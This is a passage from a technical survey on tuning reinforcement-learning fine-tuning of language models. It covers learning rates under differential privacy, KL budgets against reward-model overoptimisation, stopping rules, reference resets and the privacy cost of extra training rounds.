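| Zhao and colleagues, no privacy | 1.5B, GRPO | LoRA, rank 16 | About 8 prompts | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zhao and colleagues, private | 1.5B, GRPO | LoRA, rank 4 | 128 prompts | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The figure of 8 prompts per update is estimated from 1,740 updates in two passes over roughly 7,000 problems. The learning rates for Wu and colleagues come from the film-review task.

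Learning rates cluster around 10⁻⁶ in runs that train all the weights of a model with billions of parameters. Rates for LoRA runs vary far more, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻³. LoRA rates aren't directly comparable even with one another, because most software multiplies the LoRA update by a constant divided by the rank. Rates for plain gradient descent are even less comparable with rates for Adam.

Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate for private training that was 60 times their non-private one. Part of this gap is unrelated to privacy. The private batch was about 16 times as large, which justifies a rate about four times as high under the square-root rule. The LoRA ranks also differed.

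Privacy noise can explain some of the remaining difference in learning rate. It cut the useful part of each AdamW step to about an eighth, and a higher rate compensates for that. The private run on MATH also had only 50 updates, while the non-private run had 900. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives 0.015 with privacy and 0.0045 without. Dividing the private figure by eight to account for the noise gives 0.0019, so the useful movement in the two runs may have been similar. This ignores sampling noise, which shortens the useful part of non-private steps too.

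Raising the learning rate also increases the random movement. If the objective curved equally in every direction, the best rate under Adam would fall as noise increased. A higher rate makes sense only if most of the noise lands in directions that hardly affect the policy. Zhao and colleagues' control without a reward signal did not degrade at this rate, which supports that explanation.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the learning rates chosen for private training weren't always higher than those for non-private training. With privacy, the chosen rate was roughly double for the smallest GPT-2, 29% lower for the medium model and a tenth as large for the large one. Noise doesn't easily explain these differences, because LoRA trains five times as many weights on GPT-2 Large as on the smallest model, which makes the noise vector only 2.2 times as long, yet the private rate is 150 times lower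 than the smallest model's. Many rates may have worked about equally well, in which case the search could have picked almost any of them.

There is no reason to change the learning rate when noise is added to the preference labels rather than to the policy's gradients. Wu, Thareja and colleagues kept an ordinary rate of 10⁻⁶ in that setting.

### Why private training uses large batches and constant rates

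For private fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues followed earlier work in using a large batch, a constant learning rate and a long training run. Their private supervised stage used batches of 512 at a constant rate, while the non-private stage tried batches of 8 to 64 with cosine decay. They trained the reward model with batches of 4,096 in the private case and 64 in the non-private case. They took the same approach to private PPO.

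The large batch lowers the ratio of noise to signal, even though σ has to rise with batch size. The argument for a constant rate is that the privacy loss of a step depends on the sampling probability and σ, not on the learning rate. A step at a tenth of the rate uses as much of the privacy budget as a full-rate step but moves the policy only a tenth as far. For the same ε and peak rate, a run with linear decay to zero moves the policy about half as far in total as a constant-rate run. Private runs are also often short, and many probably end before the policy gets close enough to an optimum for decay to help.

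Privacy noise doesn't shrink as the policy improves, so a long private run should end with less error if the learning rate decays than if it stays constant. None of the private reinforcement-learning studies covered here compares the two schedules. A short decay at the end would be a reasonable compromise, because the policy could still move almost as far as it would at a constant rate.

If a triggered schedule uses response lengths measured on private prompts, one person's prompt could affect when the learning rate falls, and the standard privacy calculation doesn't cover that. Measuring length on public prompts avoids the problem. The timing then depends only on public data and on weights that are already private, so it adds no privacy loss.

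### What tuning costs in privacy

Choosing a learning rate on private data can reveal something about the data. Suppose a rate of 10⁻³ works unless the data contains one unusual record, which makes the run collapse and leads the developer to pick 10⁻⁴ instead. Anyone who sees the chosen rate learns something about that record, even if the final run is private.

Zhao and colleagues made four pilot runs for each of their two supervised baselines, using the same privacy settings as the main runs at ε = 8. For one baseline, adding the ε values of the four pilots and a final run gives an upper limit of 40. A tighter analysis would give a lower total, and the team notes that methods exist for bounding the privacy loss from tuning. As is usual, the reported privacy budget excludes the pilots. The same issue arises for Wu and colleagues, who searched learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ for private training.

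In the pilots, the safe range of learning rates also depended heavily on the task. When the model learned from its own correct answers, rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ all gave similar accuracy, so tuning brought little benefit. When it learned from reference solutions, the damage seen at the highest rate had already begun at 8 × 10⁻⁵, where accuracy was 40.6%, compared with 48.2% at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Developers can avoid most of the privacy loss from tuning the learning rate by tuning it on other data. Zhao and colleagues chose a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for private GRPO on MATH and used it unchanged on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, where the policy also improved. Choosing the rate this way used none of the privacy budget for those two datasets. For CommonsenseQA, they also excluded the 700 pilot questions from the training set, so the pilot caused no privacy loss for anyone who contributed only to the training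 set.

### A tuning procedure

No study has tested the following steps together, but each follows from the evidence above or from earlier results on noise and collapse.

1. Choose the largest batch that still improves learning per response, and settle it before tuning the rate. If the batch later changes by a factor of k, multiply an Adam rate by √k and check the result.
2. Start near 10⁻⁶ when training all the weights of a model with billions of parameters, or near 10⁻⁵ with LoRA. Warm up over the first 3–10% of steps. Try rates about three times higher and lower.
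3. Continue the trial runs past any surge in response length. In *Beyond Precision*, the rate that collapsed at step 300 looked fine at step 200. Compare runs on fresh human ratings or held-out problems, not on the training reward.
4. Repeat the best setting with at least one more seed, and prefer a somewhat lower rate if the runs disagree.
5. In the main run, hold the rate constant at first and save checkpoints often. Lambert suggests watching the share of tokens that ratio clipping affects, where more than 50% means that the policy is changing too fast. This measure works only with several gradient steps per batch. KL divergence should grow gradually.
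6. If response length surges at step s, halve the rate every 1.8s steps, or somewhat sooner, down to a tenth of the starting value. In RLHF, first check whether the longer answers are actually better. If they aren't, work on the reward model or the KL penalty before the learning rate.
7. If no surge appears, use linear or cosine decay when the length of the run is known. Otherwise, lower the rate when the gradient norm and the mismatch rise together.
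8. If the run degrades anyway, go back to a checkpoint from well before the decline and halve the rate. If a second halving doesn't help either, bias is a more likely cause than noise, and the reward, the critic and the number format deserve attention.
9. For private training, do the first four steps on public data that resembles the private data, with the same clipping norm, noise multiplier and batch size as the final run. Keep the rate constant for most of the run. Repeat the search if ε changes much, because a rate that works at ε = 4 may be too high at ε = 1.

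## How many iterations can a run afford?

A run with a well-chosen learning rate can still go on for too long. The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model was trained on. The optimiser may become unstable after hundreds or thousands of steps. In private training, extra rounds require more noise in every round. These limits have different remedies, so it helps to know which one a run will reach first.

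### When the reward model stops being a good guide

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how a policy's score from a reward model diverges from its true quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using PPO without a KL penalty. During training, the policy's score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

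If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later. The formula peaks at d* = e^(a/b − 1). Dividing by the gain at the peak removes both constants:

R(d) / R(d*) = x (1 − log x), with x = d/d*

KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the number of steps. x is therefore also the number of steps taken divided by the number at the peak.

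| Steps, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 2 | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Stopping too late is worse than stopping too early. A run half the ideal length loses 15% of the possible gain, while a run twice the ideal length loses 39%. A trainer who is unsure where the gain peaks should therefore aim for about half the KL divergence expected at the peak.

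The formula is an empirical fit, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The synthetic true score also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. But other studies have found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), such methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data, then got worse as KL divergence grew.

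### Setting a KL budget

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved, but not how good the policy was at a given distance. This result and Zheng, Dou and colleagues' finding that the penalty was essential can both be right, because a penalty can keep the optimiser stable without making the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

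A KL budget doesn't transfer between methods. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same true score, so a budget measured with best-of-N would stop PPO too early. A budget may transfer better between policy sizes, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same reward model. But that compares only two sizes, and Çağatan and Akgün found that similar divergences were harmless at some sizes and damaging at another, so it is worth checking a budget before reusing it at a different size.

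A run needs a total budget even when it uses ratio clipping. Çağatan and Akgün found that PPO kept the KL divergence between successive policies bounded even in runs that eventually over-optimised. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty, even a clipping range of 0.0001 did not prevent drift and over-optimisation.

More preference data allows a larger budget, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain is at most

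s √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, s the standard deviation of true quality, and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. With ten times as many comparisons, it is therefore worth adding only about 2.3 to the KL budget. If p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by 11%.

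Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well even when random noise changed a third of the labels, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and reweighted samples, not trained policies. Since PPO uses more KL divergence for the same gain, their rule is better for adjusting a budget when the amount of data changes than for setting one from scratch.

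### Knowing when to stop

The safest way to find the peak is to evaluate saved checkpoints with fresh human ratings. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a toy example in which the true score peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Runs that ended when the true score stopped improving lasted 9.2 steps on average and scored 0.560, compared with 19.0 steps and 0.547 for runs that used the measured score instead.

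The second rule did surprisingly well because the measured score in the toy example levels off. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the reward-model score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so a rule that stops training at a plateau might never have ended them.

Human ratings are noisy too. With 1,000 comparisons between two checkpoints, the win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. That is often too large to locate the exact peak, but the curve is flat there, so a checkpoint near the peak is almost as good.

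Automatic rules can catch unstable runs with less compute. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial if KL divergence grows by more than a set fraction for several steps in a row, or if the reward keeps falling or stays at zero. The reward condition can't detect over-optimisation, and the KL condition could stop a healthy run early on. If KL divergence grows with the square of the step count, it rises by 21% from step 10 to step 11 but only 2% from step 100 to step 101, so a threshold that suits the later steps would be too strict at the start.

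### How long the optimiser stays stable

Training stayed stable for about 300 steps in *Beyond Precision* and for at least 10,000 with PPO-max. In *Beyond Precision*, lowering the learning rate was enough to prevent the collapse. A step count is therefore meaningful only together with the learning rate, the batch size and the rest of the training setup.

The largest study of long runs is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It combines existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes as an asynchronous version of GRPO. The study models the score after compute C as

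R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain, and B sets how quickly the score approaches the ceiling. A curve fitted to the early part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the rest.

Returns diminish quickly under this formula. If B = 1, a run makes 80% of its total gain by a compute of 4 C_mid and 90% by 9 C_mid, so going from 80% to 90% takes more than twice the compute. Methods also had different ceilings, so extra iterations can't always make up for a worse recipe.

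*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, found that fitted curves extrapolated reliably only up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliably in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Over the observed range, a straight line in log C fitted as well as the S-shaped curve, although the line has no ceiling. Neither formula can predict a collapse, because both only rise. ScaleRL's results are also for verifiable rewards; with a learned reward model, extrapolating the measured score would miss the decline in true quality.

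Many runs stop improving long before they become unstable. When Rahman and colleagues trained models with GRPO on eight problems, the training reward came within 1% of its maximum after 29 to 302 updates. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before that step and at most 1.5 points afterwards. At larger scale, Zhao and colleagues report that their non-private run on MATH stayed between 51.4% and 52.7% from update 900 to update 3,494. With verifiable rewards, a flat training reward is a reasonable signal to stop training or find new problems.

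### Does resetting the reference model help?

A long run can also stall because the policy has stopped producing the best responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even with exact gradients and correct rewards. Suppose response A earns 1 and has probability 0.17, B earns 0.9 and has probability 0.7, and C earns 0 and has probability 0.13. Each response has its own weight, and the learning rate is 1. One exact policy-gradient step raises the average reward from 0.80 to 0.82 but lowers A's probability to 0.168. This happens because B is nearly as good as A and much more common, so the step increases B's weight more than A's.

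In this example, A recovers once C has almost disappeared. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that in harder cases the best response can become exponentially rare, and the policy then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy pulls the policy back only after the best response has become rare.

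Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. A strong KL penalty can then keep each stage stable, while the policy still moves a long way over several stages. In a small simulation, resets every 100 steps avoided the stall. The proof covers policies with frozen features, not full language models, but they note that two well-known recipes, ProRL and DeepSeek's, also use resets.

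Resetting the reference model does not always keep training stable. *ARMOR* (2026) describes runs that resumed from the best checkpoint and used it as the new reference. Even at β = 0.1, training improved briefly and then became unstable. Keeping the base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

In RLHF, each reset also removes a safeguard, because the KL penalty no longer counts the distance that the policy has already travelled. A faulty reward model can then lead the policy further astray. A reset is safer when the developer also collects new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k such stages adds b · d · log k to the true gain. At the distance where the true gain from a single stage peaks, using two stages would add 69% to that gain. The calculation assumes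 that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, and they did not test it.

### What an extra private round costs

Privacy limits the number of rounds less than a common rule of thumb implies. At ε = 8, with 128 prompts per round, Zhao and colleagues needed σ = 0.484 for 50 rounds on MATH and σ = 0.520 for 100 rounds on GSM8K, which has almost the same number of training prompts. Doubling the rounds therefore raised σ by only 7%. Under the rule of thumb, σ must grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so it would have risen to 0.684.

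The square-root rule is exact when every record takes part in every round. Here, a prompt has only a 1.8% chance of being in a given round, and the noise is fairly small. One measure of how much a round reveals about a record is the chi-squared divergence between the round's outcomes with and without it:

q² (e^(1/σ²) − 1)

where q is the chance that the record takes part. Over T rounds these amounts roughly add up, so doubling T means that e^(1/σ²) − 1 has to halve. When σ is large, that expression is close to 1/σ², which gives the square-root rule. At σ = 0.484 it is about 70, and it falls so steeply that raising σ to 0.53 is enough to halve it. The accountant's more precise figure for the same data is 0.519.

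Most of the privacy loss comes from rare runs in which the trainer draws the record several times and the noise doesn't hide it. Slightly more noise makes these runs much rarer. For the same reason, going from 50 to 100 rounds with σ fixed at 0.612 raised ε only from 4.2 to 5.0.

The table extends this to longer runs. The first two values of σ come from the accountant, and the others come from the approximation. The last column compares the sum of a steady signal over the run with the accumulated noise, relative to the 50-round run.

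| Rounds | σ needed at ε = 8 | σ under the square-root rule | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 6,400 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

At a fixed ε, longer private runs should therefore learn more reliably, though the benefit should level off once σ passes about 1. Direct evidence is limited. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the updates for a supervised baseline and recalibrated the noise, accuracy rose by 0.54 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.06.

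The developer has to fix the number of rounds in advance because σ depends on it. But the privacy guarantee covers every checkpoint, so the developer can plan for more rounds than necessary and use public data to choose an earlier checkpoint without any extra privacy loss.

### Counting updates in private PPO

The number of updates in Wu and colleagues' runs can be calculated from the settings they report. Their appendix lists no changes for non-private summarisation, so the figure for it assumes the same settings as for film reviews.

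| Run | Prompts | Responses per update | Passes over each batch | Passes over the data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, private | 12,500 | 256 | 1 | 100 | About 4,900 |
| Film reviews, no privacy | 25,000 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 6,250 |
| Summarisation, private | 200,000 | 256 | 1 | 1 | About 780 |
| Summarisation, no privacy | 200,000 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 50,000 |

The private and non-private film-review runs had similar numbers of updates, but the private summarisation run had only about 1/64 as many as its non-private counterpart. This probably explains part of the much larger gap between private and non-private results on summarisation. Wu and colleagues say that the short training hurts private performance.

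More rounds would have weakened privacy only slightly there. If σ was near 0.5, ten passes over the posts would have required a σ of about 0.74 for the same ε, while the square-root rule gives 1.6. The film-review run was already near the point where longer training stops helping. A rough calculation puts its σ at about 1.6 for ε = 4, and doubling the rounds would have required about a third more noise, with almost no improvement in the overall ratio.

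### A worked plan

Suppose a developer has 7,000 private prompts and a reward model trained on public comparisons. They want ε = 8 and plan to make one update per round of 128 prompts. They first run a pilot on similar public prompts with σ = 0.6 and the same batch size, clipping norm and learning rate as the final run.

**Reward model.** Human raters scored the pilot's checkpoints highest at a KL divergence of about 20. The divergence was 2.5 at step 100 and grew with the square of the step count, so it reached 20 near step 280. The developer limits the divergence to 10, which the policy should reach around step 200 with about 95% of the possible gain.

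The pilot's gradient norm starts to climb at step 300. The same happens with a second seed, so the limit at this learning rate is 300 steps.

By the approximation above, σ = 0.6 allows about 260 rounds at a privacy budget of ε = 8. The developer confirms this number with a privacy accountant before the final run.

The reward model sets the shortest limit, so the run should end near step 200. The developer still plans for 260 rounds, because a noisy run may move more slowly than the pilot. Planning for 200 would have lowered σ only to 0.57. During the run, the developer measures KL divergence and collects ratings on public prompts every 25 steps, and stops when the divergence reaches 10 or the ratings clearly fall.

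Halving the learning rate is a good use of spare compute. The policy then needs about 400 steps to travel the same distance, and σ rises to 0.65, but the signal-to-noise ratio improves by about a quarter. The optimiser should also stay stable for longer.

Extra steps won't help if the ratings peak at a quality that is still too low. The developer then needs to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and reset the reference policy. If the comparisons come from users whose data must be kept private, the new reward model has to be trained privately as well. If the same users also wrote the prompts, the reward model's ε adds to the policy's.
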